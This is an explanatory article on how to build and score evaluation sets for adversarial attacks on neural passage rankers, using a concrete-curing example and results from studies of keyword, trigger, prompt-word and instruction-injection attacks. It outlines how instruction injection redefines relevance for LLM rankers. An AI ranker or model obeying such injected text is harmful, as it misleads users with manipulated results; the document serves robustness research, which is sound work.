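# Constructing evaluation sets for adversarial attacks on neural passage rankers

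## What is being attacked, and what must a test set contain?

A neural passage ranker is a machine-learning model that ranks short texts by how well they answer a query. Web search engines use these rankers, and so do chatbots that look up sources before they reply. A high rank brings readers, so people who publish text have a motive to manipulate their text so that it ranks higher. Dishonest search engine optimization long relied on stuffing pages with keywords. Neural rankers are vulnerable to keyword stuffing and to several newer attacks.

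Researchers build evaluation sets to measure how easily an attacker can fool a ranker. They take queries and passages, alter some of the passages, and compare the ranker's output before and after. There is no standard method, so two teams can test the same model and report quite different figures because they altered different passages or counted success differently.

### Two stages, four kinds of ranker

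A neural model is too slow to read millions of passages for every query, so search systems usually work in two stages (Liu, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*). A fast first stage selects a small set of candidates from the collection, and a neural model (the reranker) then ranks them.

The first stage is often BM25, a word-matching formula that dates from the 1980s and 1990s and involves no neural network. It scores a passage $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

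$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the passage, $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that are rare in the collection, $|d|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the operator sets. Repeating a query word raises the score, but by less each time. Adding a word that is not in the query can only lower the score, since it makes the passage longer. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) found that, on one set of test queries, adding a single off-query word lowered passages by 22 places on average under BM25. So an attack that works on the reranker may lower the passage's rank at the first stage, and a test that gives the passage directly to the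 reranker (a frozen context) will miss that.

Rerankers come in four kinds, and it helps to follow one query through all of them. Take "how long does concrete take to cure" and four passages that BM25 might return:

- **A** is a short note from a builder's guide, which gives 28 days as the usual time.
- **B** is a long piece on laying a patio. Somewhere between the gravel and the edging it mentions that the slab needs about four weeks.
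- **C** explains the difference between cement and concrete.
- **D** is a shop's page for garden furniture, including a concrete table.

The shop would like D to come first.

In *pointwise ranking*, the model scores each passage alone, and the system sorts the passages by score. Many attack studies use the pointwise ranker monoT5, which places the query and one passage in a fixed prompt and scores the passage by the probability that the next word would be "true". Suppose A gets 0.92, B 0.71, C 0.40 and D 0.03. The shop's edits to D can change only D's score. D needs more than 0.40 to pass C and more than 0.92 to come first.

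In *pairwise ranking*, the model compares two passages at a time and picks the more relevant one. Four passages, A to D, make six pairs. If the system ranks passages by number of wins, a sound model gives A three wins, B two, C one and D none. D appears in three comparisons. An attack in D's text that flips all three moves D to first place with three wins, while one that flips only the comparison with C moves D to third.

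*Listwise ranking* gives the model all four passages at once, and the model writes out an order, ideally A, B, C, D. The text inside D is in the same input as its competitors, so it can also affect how the model treats them. *Setwise ranking* also shows the passages together but asks only for the best one. The model picks A, then the system removes A and asks again, repeating this until it has a ranking. For longer lists, the system uses a sorting algorithm such as heapsort, comparing small sets instead of pairs.

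The choice between the four depends mostly on compute and access. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) tabulates the number of model calls. Pointwise ranking of $N$ passages takes $N$ calls, and comparing all pairs takes $N(N-1)/2$, so a hundred candidates need 100 calls pointwise and 4,950 pairwise. Setwise heapsort needs on the order of $k\log_c N$ calls to find the top $k$ passages with sets of size $c$. Listwise ranking needs few calls, but the model has to generate a whole list each time, and quality drops when the list gets long. Pointwise scoring with a large language model usually requires the model's internal probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold, as *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

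Yin and colleagues don't test pointwise ranking, in which the model scores each passage separately, because the attacks they study target the model's preference between passages. Parry and colleagues concentrate on monoT5 and other pointwise models. A reader therefore can't compare the two sets of results directly to learn which kind of ranker is safest.

### The data

Most studies in this area use *MS MARCO*, a collection built by Microsoft researchers (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). They sampled about a million questions from Bing's search logs and used Bing to retrieve an average of ten passages for each. Human editors wrote answers from those passages and marked the ones they had used. The pooled collection contains 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents.

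The marks are sparse, and Bajaj and colleagues warn that they are incomplete because the editors did not have to mark every passage that contained the answer. This does little harm when training a ranker, but it complicates an attack test. An unmarked passage may be a good answer, in which case the ranker has not failed if an attack promotes it.

Better labels exist for a small number of queries. TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST, held a Deep Learning track on the same passages. In the first year, teams submitted rankings for 200 queries, and NIST assessors graded passages for a subset of them. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports 43 usable queries with 9,260 judgments. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reports another 54 queries with 11,386 judgments.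 Later editions use a second version of MS MARCO, which Parry and colleagues avoid because other researchers have advised against it.

The assessors used four relevance grades, and the concrete example has one passage for each:

| Grade | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | The passage is about the query and has the exact answer | A |
| 2 | Highly relevant | It has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material | B |
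| 1 | Related | It is on the topic but does not answer | C |
| 0 | Irrelevant | It has nothing to do with the query | D |

For measures that require binary relevance labels, the track counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant and grades 0 and 1 as non-relevant. A study that attacks "non-relevant" passages should therefore state whether it includes grade 1. When Yin and colleagues test whole rankings, they alter only grade 0 passages.

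Anyone who reuses the grades also needs to know how the assessors chose which passages to judge. They began with every passage that at least one team had ranked in its top ten, plus those with an MS MARCO label. A classifier then selected a hundred more that looked likely to be relevant, and judging continued for queries with many good answers. NIST dropped queries with fewer than three relevant passages and those where more than 60 percent of the judged passages were relevant.

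A judged passage with grade 0 is typically a near miss that a search system or the classifier selected as plausibly relevant, so an attacker probably has less work to do starting from it than from a random passage in the collection. Most candidates have no grade at all. The 2019 queries have about 215 judgments each, while the track's reranking task gives the model the top 1,000 passages from BM25, which leaves at least 785 ungraded for an average query. Standard scoring treats those as grade 0.

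The number of relevant passages per query also varies widely, from 3 to 219 among the 43 queries from 2019. Pushing a bad passage into the top ten displaces one of very few good answers when a query has 3, but when it has 219, many others can replace the lost one.

### Scoring a whole ranking

The track's main measure is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain at rank ten. It looks at the first ten results, gives credit for each one's grade, and gives less credit the further down it stands:

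$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at rank $i$, and IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible order of the judged passages, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

For the order A, B, C, D the grades are 3, 2, 1, 0, and the sum is

$$\frac{3}{1}+\frac{2}{1.585}+\frac{1}{2}+0=4.76$$

If these four are the only passages, that is also the ideal, so nDCG@10 is 1. Now let an attack lift D to the top, so that the order becomes D, A, B, C:

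$$0+\frac{3}{1.585}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{1}{2.322}=3.32$$

The score falls to 3.32/4.76, or 0.70. If D passes only C, the score is 0.985, which is hardly a change.

This version uses linear gain, so a grade of 3 counts three times as much as a grade of 1. *RankSHAP* (2024) uses the same formula and credits the measure to Järvelin and Kekäläinen. Others replace $g_i$ with $2^{g_i}-1$, so that grade 3 counts seven times as much as grade 1, and *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) lists both as typical. With the second choice, the score after D jumps to the top would be 0.68. The difference is small here, but readers can't reproduce a study's figures exactly if it doesn't name its gain function.

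On the 2019 queries, Yin and colleagues measured 0.51 for BM25 alone and 0.75 after Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model, reranked its results without any attack. Gains of that size are why operators use neural rerankers. How a system presents the passages can matter nearly as much. On the same queries, Dedov got 0.58 from a listwise run in which GPT-4.1-mini read all the candidates at once, and 0.71 from a method that ranks small overlapping blocks and merges the results.

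### What attackers do, and what they know

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on neural rankers by how they change the passage. In *word substitution*, the attacker replaces a few words with synonyms that raise the passage's score while keeping its meaning roughly the same. A *trigger* attack inserts generated text at a fixed position, often the beginning. Other attacks combine changes to words, phrases and sentences.

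Two further families matter for rankers built on language models. *Content injection* adds query words or unrelated sentences to the passage, but no instructions, and is the most similar to old keyword stuffing. *Instruction injection* adds instructions to the model on how to rank. Yin and colleagues test two variants of it from earlier work by Qian and colleagues. The first replaces the ranking task with a different one, and the second keeps the task but redefines "relevant".

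Some attacks fall between these groups. Parry and colleagues add words from the ranker's prompt template to a passage up to five times, at the start, at the end or at a random position. They call this prompt injection, although a person would not recognize the added words as an instruction. They also use language models to rewrite passages so that such words appear in ordinary sentences.

Crude methods often work well, which complicates the comparison. According to Liu and colleagues, PRADA, an early word-substitution attack, beat keyword spamming by only 3.9 percent in success rate. Its main advantage was being harder to detect, because search engines catch keyword spam easily. Many studies therefore also report how natural the altered text looks, using spam detectors, grammar checkers, a language model's estimate of fluency, or human readers. If a study reports only a success rate, a simple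 filter may be enough to stop the attack.

Any attacker can edit their own passage. Beyond that, it makes a large difference which of four things they know:

- **The query.** An attacker who knows it can tailor the passage to it. One who doesn't needs an alteration that works for any query.
- **The prompt.** For a ranker built on a language model, this is the fixed text around the query and the passages.
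- **The scores.** A system may reveal a number for each passage, or only the final order.
- **The weights.** These are the model's internal parameters. With them an attacker can compute which small change to the text raises the score most.

Liu and colleagues call an attack with full access to the weights *white-box* and one without it *black-box*. A black-box attacker can still send the system many queries, collect the rankings, train a substitute model to imitate them, and then attack the substitute, hoping the same attack works on the original. Parry and colleagues assume an attacker with much less access, who knows the prompt and the words the model answers with, but not the query or the weights.

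These assumptions shape the test set. If the attacker knows the query, the researcher has to alter the passage separately for each query it is paired with; otherwise, one altered passage can be used for every query that retrieves it. When the attacker tunes the text against a particular model, the altered passages are partly specific to that model and may not be a reliable test of other rankers.

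### The six parts of an attack test set

Whatever the attack, a researcher has to settle six things before any figure comes out.

| Part | What it fixes | In the concrete example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The searches to test | "how long does concrete take to cure" |
| Passages shown | What the ranker sees along with the attacked passage | A, B, C and D |
| Target rule | Which passage carries the attack | The one with grade 0, so D |
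| Alteration | What the attacker changes, and where | One sentence at the end of D |
| Clean run | The ranker's output before the change | A, B, C, D |
| Success rule | Which change in the output counts | D comes first |

Parry and colleagues use the TREC queries from 2019 and 2020 and give the ranker the top 1,000 passages from BM25. They alter one passage at a time and leave the rest of the collection unchanged. An attack succeeds if the passage's rank improves at all.

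Yin and colleagues, following Qian and colleagues, use the same two sets of queries for their success rates but give the ranker only two or four passages, chosen by grade. They first run the ranker on the clean passages and pick the target from those it did not choose as best. An attack succeeds only if the ranker then chooses the target as best.

Suppose an attack on D moves it past C and no further. This counts as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second, even though the ranker and the altered text are the same. The target rule can also change the result. A study that always attacked passages from the bottom of a long list would leave plenty of room for small improvements, whereas B, in second place, can rise by only one position.

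An ordinary relevance collection such as TREC Deep Learning supplies the queries and, through its reranking task, the candidate passages. It was not designed to test attacks, so it has no rule for choosing a target and no altered text. It also can't supply the clean run, which is the ranking before any text is altered, because each ranker needs its own. nDCG@10 can't serve as the success rule, because it scores the top ten results together and an attack's success depends on one particular passage.

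The grades carry over in part, since they show which passages were bad to begin with. But an assessor graded the original text, so if the attacker adds three sentences about curing times to D, no one has judged whether the new D still deserves a 0. Craswell and colleagues tested whether the 2019 collection is reusable by simulating leaving out each team's rankings when choosing what to judge. The order of the systems hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.98). This is good evidence that the collection can fairly compare new rankers on the *original* passages, but it doesn't apply to passages that someone rewrites afterwards.

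So researchers fill in the missing parts themselves. According to Liu and colleagues, they usually train a ranker on the MS MARCO training data, choose held-out queries to attack, and sample some passages from each ranked list as targets. A few ready-made collections exist. One, ASRC, contains documents that people modified by hand, but it has only 31 queries and 1,279 documents.

### Whose problem is it?

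Parry and colleagues distinguish two perspectives that need different measurements. A *content provider*, such as the furniture shop, wants one passage to rise and doesn't care what happens to the others. To measure an attack from the content provider's perspective, they alter a single passage and record how its rank changes. A *search provider* wants the whole ranking to stay good and cares about one passage only to the extent that users see it.

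The number of places a content provider gains can be unrelated to the change in nDCG@10. If D climbs from rank 900 to rank 300, the provider gains 600 places, but nDCG@10 stays the same because the top ten has not changed. Conversely, many small promotions from just outside the top ten can push several good answers out of it, even though no single attacker gains much.

A researcher measuring the search provider's risk has to decide how many passages carry the attack at once. Yin and colleagues alter every grade-0 passage among the hundred candidates. Parry and colleagues construct two extremes, giving each attacked passage whichever attack moved it most. In the worst case they attack all the non-relevant passages and none of the relevant ones, and in the best case they do the reverse. For ColBERT, a neural ranker that compares query and passage word by word, nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries was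 0.68 without attacks, 0.66 in the worst case and 0.71 in the best. BM25 stayed at 0.48 throughout.

A real search engine would presumably fall between these extremes, since the owners of good pages also want to rank higher. In the best case, nDCG@10 rose even though every relevant passage contained manipulated text, so the metric can't be relied on to detect attacks.

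## Which passage in a ranked list should carry the attack, and how is its rise measured?

The simplest attack test alters one passage, leaves the rest of the list alone, and records where the altered passage ends up. With a pointwise ranker this is also very cheap, because an edit to D changes only D's score. The researcher scores the new D once and counts how many of the old scores are still higher:

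$$r' = 1+\left|\{\,j\neq t : s_j > s'_t\,\}\right|$$

Here $t$ is the target passage, $s'_t$ is its score after the edit, $s_j$ is the clean score of each other passage, and $r'$ is the new rank. The clean scores in the concrete example were 0.92, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.03. If an extra sentence raises D's score to 0.55, two passages still score higher, so D ranks third.

The saving grows with the length of the list. If a query has 1,000 candidates and the researcher tests ten targets one at a time, reranking the full list for each target takes 10,000 scores on top of the clean run, while rescoring only the attacked passage takes ten. This shortcut doesn't work for listwise or setwise rankers because they process passages together.

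Researchers who attack pointwise rankers can therefore use thousands of targets. They still have to decide which ranks to take them from, and published studies differ considerably on this.

### How studies pick the target

In an early study, *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) ran the attack in the opposite direction, changing a few words in relevant passages that the ranker had placed in the top five to push them down. They used 240 queries from WikiQA, a question-answering collection, and 220 from MS MARCO, and gave the ranker 50 passages per query, five of them relevant. They measured the damage to the list with the shortcut above, replacing one old score with the new one and recomputing the share of relevant passages in the top five.

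Lowering a relevant passage gives a result that is easy to interpret. If the edit keeps the passage's meaning, the passage still belongs near the top, so its fall is the ranker's mistake. This is a less realistic attack, though, because an attacker such as a furniture shop usually can't edit someone else's page, such as a builder's guide.

Later studies promote passages instead. The word-substitution attack PRADA, which changes up to 20 words of a passage, used a rule for choosing targets that other studies copied. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 MS MARCO queries and had the ranker reorder the top 100 passages from BM25. They then drew one passage at random from each block of ten ranks between 11 and 100 (11–20, 21–30 and so on), giving nine targets per query and 1,800 in all. They left out the top ten on the grounds that those passages don't need promotion, but this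 is debatable, since a publisher would presumably still prefer first place to ninth.

In the same year, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, attacked passages at the other end of the list. They sampled 100 of the 200 TREC 2019 queries, had the ranker order 1,000 candidates for each, and attacked the five it placed last. Their attack, which they build using an imitation of the victim model, adds a six-word trigger to the front of the passage.

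*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of defences, applied PRADA's rule to 1,000 queries. It used the same nine blocks but, unlike PRADA, put all nine altered passages into the list together, so the targets compete with one another. Suppose a passage is at rank 15 and its edit is worth two places. Tested alone, it moves to 13 and counts as a success. If three altered passages from further down jump over it, it ends at 16 and counts as a failure, although its own score rose just as much. With a pointwise ranker, both results can be computed from the same scores, so a study could report both. The joint version is closer to a search engine that many publishers are trying to manipulate at once.

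Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, combined the middle of the list with the bottom. They credit the design to Chen and colleagues, who introduced an earlier attack called IDEM. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries they took ten targets from the ranker's ordering of 1,000 candidates, in two groups:

- **Easy-5** has one random passage from each block of ten between ranks 51 and 100.
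- **Hard-5** has the last five passages, at ranks 996 to 1,000.

That makes 10,000 targets. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, reused both groups to test a newer attack, CRAFT, on 200 MS MARCO queries and on all 200 queries from each of the two TREC years.

The names "easy" and "hard" describe only how far a target starts from the top, and only for the ranker whose list supplied the targets. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested their attacked passages on a second ranker, ELECTRA, the Easy-5 group rose by 136 places on average. A passage that starts between ranks 51 and 100 can't rise that far, so many of these "easy" targets must have started much lower in ELECTRA's list.

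Together, these promotion studies target passages at ranks 11 to 100 and in the last five places. None targets a passage between ranks 101 and 995, where most candidates are.

### Attacking every candidate

Parry and colleagues targeted each query's 1,000 BM25 candidates in turn rather than a sample of them. This is practical because words that don't depend on the query take almost no effort to add. The 43 judged queries from 2019 give up to 43,000 test cases for each combination of word, position and number of repetitions.

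Testing every candidate passage avoids having to choose starting ranks, but the average then mostly reflects passages that few people ever see. Nine hundred of the thousand candidates start below rank 100. Parry and colleagues broke the results down by starting rank and found that adding words had less effect on monoT5 for passages near the top than for those around ranks 500 to 700. The average over the whole list therefore overstates the effect near the top, where readers would notice it.

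The results also varied widely with model size. On the base version of monoT5, putting the prompt word "relevant" at the start of a passage five times raised it by an average of 63.6 places for the 2019 queries, and 78 percent of passages rose. For the 2020 queries, the average gain was 51.2 places, and 75 percent rose. On the largest version, with three billion parameters, the same word produced a reported loss of 4.3 places for the 2019 queries. The position and number of repetitions vary from figure to figure, and each appears to be the best setting the researchers found for that word and model. If so, the gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of up to fifteen settings using the same queries on which they measured the gains.

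To test whether prompt words work because of their role in the prompt or whether any added text would do, the researchers also inserted control words, which take up the same number of tokens (the units in which the model reads text) but have no special role in the prompt. Insertions containing the control word "information" raised passages significantly in most cases. On the smallest monoT5, the gain reached 111 places for the 2019 queries, compared with 12.8 for the prompt word "relevant".

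The results with "false" undermine the original explanation, which was that a passage could answer the relevance question in advance and the model's output would then stay consistent with that answer. If so, adding the prompt's label with "false" should lower a passage's rank. On the base model, it instead raised passages by 47.4 places for the 2019 queries, compared with 31.1 when the label came with "true". The large model showed the same pattern, while on the smallest model "true" was ahead by about a place or less.

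Synonyms generally failed, but here too there were exceptions. Adding "important" produced a gain of 42 places on the three-billion-parameter model, which had resisted "relevant". The rankers are clearly easy to disturb, but what disturbs them is much less clear. Without control words, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the prompt.

### Measuring the rise

Suppose a test has a set $T$ of query and target pairs. Write $r$ for the target's rank in the clean run and $r'$ for its rank in the attacked run, where a smaller number is better. The most common measure is the attack success rate, which in these studies usually counts any rise at all:

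$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T}\mathbf{1}[\,r'<r\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Mean rank change, which some papers call average boost, records how far the passages moved:

$$\text{MRC}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T}(r-r')$$

Entry into the top $k$, usually with $k$ set to 10 or 50, counts passages that cross a fixed line:

$$\text{Top-}k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T}\mathbf{1}[\,r>k \text{ and } r'\le k\,]$$

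A normalized rank shift divides the rise by some measure of how large it could have been. One natural version uses the number of places above the target:

$$\text{NRS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T}\frac{r-r'}{r-1}$$

A passage that reaches first place scores 1 on this version, wherever it started. The formula is undefined for a passage that starts in first place, and it heavily penalizes falls from near the top. For example, a drop from rank 2 to rank 50 scores −48.

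Now compare two attacks. One lifts a passage from 900 to 700, and the other lifts a passage from 12 to 8.

| Measure | 900 to 700 | 12 to 8 | Which looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Places gained | 200 | 4 | The first |
| Entry into the top 10 | 0 | 1 | The second |
| Entry into the top 50 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Share of available places gained | 0.22 | 0.36 | The second |
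| Gain in nDCG position weight | 0.004 | 0.045 | The second |

The last row uses nDCG's discount factor, $1/\log_2(r+1)$. On that scale, the four-place rise is more than ten times as large as the 200-place rise.

The second attack is better for the furniture shop, since hardly anyone will scroll to rank 700. Someone studying the ranker itself might still care about the first, but its 200-place rise may reflect only a small change in score if many weak candidates have nearly the same score.

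Papers also define entry into the top 50 differently. Bigdeli and colleagues count it only if the passage started outside the top 50, as in the formula above. *Led to Mislead* counts any passage that finishes there, so the move from 12 to 8 would count. The two definitions give the same result for Easy-5 and Hard-5 on the ranker that supplied the targets, because every target starts below rank 50. The results can differ when a researcher uses the same passages with another ranker.

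Published results contain reversals as sharp as the one in the table, and a reader who saw only the success rates would pick the wrong attack. *Order-Disorder* reports a test in which triggers built on an imitation of one ranker were used against another, BERT-Large. HotFlip, an older method that swaps words one at a time, raised 88.4 percent of its targets, while the paper's own attack, PAT, raised only 47.2 percent. But HotFlip's targets rose by an average of 39 places and none reached the top 100, whereas PAT's rose by an average of 316 and 19.4 percent reached the top 100.

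A few large moves can dominate the mean rank change. On the smallest monoT5, Parry and colleagues report a mean gain of 2.9 places from the word "relevant" for the 2020 queries, even though only 41 percent of the passages rose. Those passages rose far enough to make the mean positive, although the rest stayed in place or fell.

The same thing can happen between two strong attacks. In tests on Hard-5 by Bigdeli and colleagues, putting the query at the front of the passage raised it 955 places on average, slightly more than EMPRA's 948. But EMPRA brought 64.9 percent of these passages into the top ten, compared with 47.8 percent for the plain query. When passages start near rank 1,000, the average depends heavily on how many stop partway up, and is a poor guide to how many reach the top ten.

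### What the starting rank does to the results

PRADA's success rate varied with the target's starting rank. On MS MARCO's full documents, which are much longer than passages, the attack raised 96.7 percent of targets overall, but only 84.5 percent of those that started at ranks 11 to 20 and 87.5 percent of those at ranks 91 to 100. With nine equal blocks of ten ranks, the other seven must have averaged almost 100 percent. A study that sampled only ranks 21 to 90 would therefore have found almost no failures.

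Documents near the top are hard to promote, presumably because they have few places to gain and strong competitors above them. The dip at the bottom of the list surprised Wu and colleagues, who suggest those documents may be too irrelevant for synonyms to help. PRADA succeeded less often on passages, which offer fewer words to replace. Its success rate there was 91.4 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for crude repetition of query words.

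The Easy-5 and Hard-5 groups show the effect of starting rank on a larger scale. EMPRA generates sentences close in meaning both to the target passage and to the query or the top-ranked passage. It tries each sentence at every position and keeps the version with the best balance of coherence and relevance, using a helper model to judge relevance. With a helper trained to imitate the victim, EMPRA raised 99.9 percent of the passages in both groups, and put 95.6 percent of Easy-5 and 64.9 percent of Hard-5 into the top ten. With a general-purpose helper not trained on the victim's output, it still raised 99.7 percent of Easy-5 and 99.6 percent of Hard-5, but top-ten entry fell to 74.3 and 35.1 percent.

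This is a ceiling effect. When nearly every passage rises under every version of an attack, the success rate can't show which version is better. Average gain has the same problem on Easy-5. These targets start at about rank 75.5 on average, so the largest possible mean gain is 74.5 places. EMPRA achieved 72.5, and the plain query achieved 70.3.

In the same tests, PRADA raised 77.9 percent of the Easy-5 passages but brought only 3.5 percent of them into the top ten. On Hard-5, its top-ten rate was 0.0 percent. Both groups are worth keeping, because the easy one is needed to detect any effect from weak attacks and the hard one to distinguish between strong attacks.

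CRAFT's results illustrate this well. The attack trains a large language model on examples that had already worked against the ranker, teaching it to write one sentence to insert into the target passage. The table gives results for the better of CRAFT's two versions against the ranker it was trained on. All figures are percentages except the places gained. The last column gives EMPRA's top-ten rate in the same tests.

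| Queries | Group | Any rise | Top 10 | Top 50 | Mean places gained | EMPRA's top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Easy-5 | 99.4 | 44.5 | 95.8 | 59.7 | 43.5 |
| MS MARCO | Hard-5 | 100.0 | 22.2 | 70.5 | 940.5 | 10.7 |
| TREC 2019 | Easy-5 | 99.9 | 79.5 | 98.4 | 67.6 | 78.7 |
| TREC 2019 | Hard-5 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 84.1 | 958.2 | 44.2 |
| TREC 2020 | Easy-5 | 99.6 | 79.7 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 78.3 |
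| TREC 2020 | Hard-5 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 81.4 | 960.3 | 44.6 |

On Easy-5, the two attacks perform almost equally, and Bigdeli and colleagues report no significant difference in top-ten entry. On Hard-5, CRAFT leads by about nine to thirteen percentage points and significantly outperforms every other attack they tested. The evidence that CRAFT is the stronger attack therefore comes mainly from passages at the very bottom of the list.

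Whether Easy-5 or Hard-5 passages look more vulnerable depends on the measure. On the MS MARCO queries, CRAFT put twice as many Easy-5 passages into the top ten as Hard-5 passages. But Hard-5 passages gained 94 percent of the places available to them (940.5 of 997), compared with 80 percent for Easy-5 passages (59.7 of 74.5). The measures can disagree because a passage that climbs from 998 to 58 has gained most of the available places but is still well outside the top ten.

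### The queries matter as well

The MS MARCO results in the table are far lower than the TREC results and also far lower than EMPRA's earlier results. Against the same ranker, EMPRA's top-ten rate on Easy-5 was previously 95.6 percent with the imitation helper and 74.3 percent with the general one, but here it is 43.5 percent. The low MS MARCO results are more likely due to how the researchers chose the test queries than to TREC queries being easier to attack.

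To train CRAFT, its developers first built attack sentences for the targets of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. They kept an example only if it moved an Easy-5 passage into the top ten or a Hard-5 passage into the top 50. At least one example passed for 875 queries, and none passed for the other 125. They trained on 800 of the 875 and tested on the remaining 75 plus all 125 failures. Those 125 queries were 12.5% of the original set and 62.5% of the test set.

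The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The first attack moved 3,110 of the 5,000 Easy-5 passages into the top ten, or 62 percent. All of those successes came from the 875 queries, which had 4,375 Easy-5 passages, so the rate among them was 71 percent. The other 125 queries had a rate of zero. A test set with 75 queries of the first kind and 125 of the second would then give about

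$$\frac{75}{200}\times 71\% \approx 27\%$$

The choice of queries alone would lower the same attack's result on the same ranker from 62 to 27 percent. This makes CRAFT's 44.5 percent better than it first appears. It also means that the MS MARCO figures are not comparable with those from the earlier EMPRA experiment, even though both studies use the same collection, ranker and target group names.

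Selecting only the examples that passed the filter would be worse. Their top-ten rate on Easy-5 is 100 percent because reaching the top ten was the condition for keeping them. They are useful as training data, but that rate doesn't measure how often the attack works.

The comparison by position has a similar problem. Before filtering, Bigdeli and colleagues kept the best insertion point for each passage. When that point was the beginning, 73 percent of Easy-5 passages reached the top ten, compared with only 22 percent when it was after the fourth sentence or later. Position alone may not explain this gap, because a passage for which a late insertion worked best may be one on which nothing worked well. Trying every passage at every position and averaging all the attempts at each position would separate the effect of position from differences between passages.

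### Should any rise count as a success?

There is a reasonable case for counting every rise. A pointwise ranker gives the same text the same score each time, at least in principle, so even a move of one place is caused by the edit. If the edit preserves the meaning, an ideal ranker wouldn't move the passage. Liu and colleagues define robustness this way in their work on defences, and a strict measure suits that purpose. Under PRADA-style attacks, 92.1 percent of targets rose with an ordinary BERT ranker, compared with 36.1 percent with their best training method.

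Passages often rise for reasons unrelated to the attack's design. In the same experiment, 56.4 percent of the altered passages rose under BM25, although the researchers had made them to fool BERT. Some synonyms presumably matched the query's words, and others shortened the text. This makes it hard to interpret the attack's 55.1 percent success rate against the BERT ranker after standard adversarial training.

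Raval and Verma measured the background rate by replacing one randomly chosen word with its nearest neighbour in meaning. This lowered between 50 and 67 percent of the relevant passages by at least one place, depending on the ranker and the data, but at most 2 percent by five places or more. Their strongest one-word attack lowered all of the passages by at least one place, so only the stricter threshold showed a difference between rankers. On MS MARCO, the attack lowered 87 and 89 percent of passages by five places or more for two of the three rankers, but only 11 percent for the third.

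Their measure is easy to adapt for promotion. Instead of any rise, a study can count a success only when the passage gains at least $k$ places:

$$\text{S@}k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T}\mathbf{1}[\,r-r'\ge k\,]$$

A fixed $k$ isn't ideal either, since moving five places matters much more at rank 12 than at rank 900. Raval and Verma also counted the non-relevant passages that a target fell below, which at least ties the movement to a worse result for the reader. On MS MARCO, changing one word pushed relevant passages below an average of 11.5 non-relevant ones for the most vulnerable ranker.

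But random edits don't always raise many passages. Wu and colleagues tried several ways of replacing 20 words of a passage with random ones, and only 9 to 21 percent of passages rose. PRADA's 91.4 percent is impressive by comparison, even if each rise was small. On long documents, replacing the first 50 words with random ones raised 65.9 percent of the targets, while replacing the last 50 raised 10.7 percent. The background rate therefore has to be measured with the same kind of edit, in the same place, on the same targets.

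If any rise counts as a success, the success rate is probably high for targets at the bottom of the list. A passage in last place can't fall, and one at rank 996 of 1,000 can fall by only four places. The ranker has also given these passages its lowest scores, so many changes to the text are likely to raise their scores a little. The results for the older attacks in the CRAFT comparison fit this. On the MS MARCO queries, PAT raised 46.8 percent of the Easy-5 passages and 80.1 percent of the Hard-5 passages, and PRADA and another trigger attack, Brittle-BERT, also succeeded more often on the Hard-5 passages. PAT lowered the Easy-5 passages by 3.3 places on average.

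Success rates also depend on how an attack searches for its text. PRADA checks the victim's ranking after each replacement and keeps the new word only if the passage has moved up. CRAFT samples several sentences, tries each at different positions, queries the victim ranker for the resulting ranks, and keeps whichever version ranks highest, including the unaltered passage. Neither attack can lower a passage's rank in its own test, so a success rate near 100 percent means that, for nearly every passage, at least one of many attempts gained at least one place. Parry and colleagues insert fixed words without checking the effect on each passage, so some of their passages fall. Their 78 percent and CRAFT's 99.4 percent therefore measure different things, even though the formula is the same.

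A fair control would test as many harmless edits as the attack tests adversarial ones. If an attack can try 50 sentences and keep the best, the control should try 50 unrelated sentences of the same length and keep the best. Parry and colleagues' control words come closest among these studies, because they match the attack's length and are tested in the same settings. The EMPRA and CRAFT experiments compare their attacks only with other attacks, so it is unclear how many Hard-5 passages would have risen with almost any added sentence.

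## How can a test show that the promoted passage did not deserve its new rank?

Counting a rise in rank as a successful attack assumes that the passage should have stayed where it was. That assumption can be wrong, because the assessor graded only the original text, and an edit can improve a bad answer enough to deserve the higher rank.

The furniture shop's page, D, has grade 0 for "how long does concrete take to cure". Suppose the shop adds a sentence saying that it cures its tables for 28 days, the usual time for concrete. Most of the page is still about furniture, but it now contains the answer, so an assessor would probably give it a 2. It deserves to rank above C, which has grade 1. If the shop instead copies the question to the top of the page without answering it, the page is as useless as before, and a ranker that places it above C has made a mistake. Both rises count equally toward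 a success rate.

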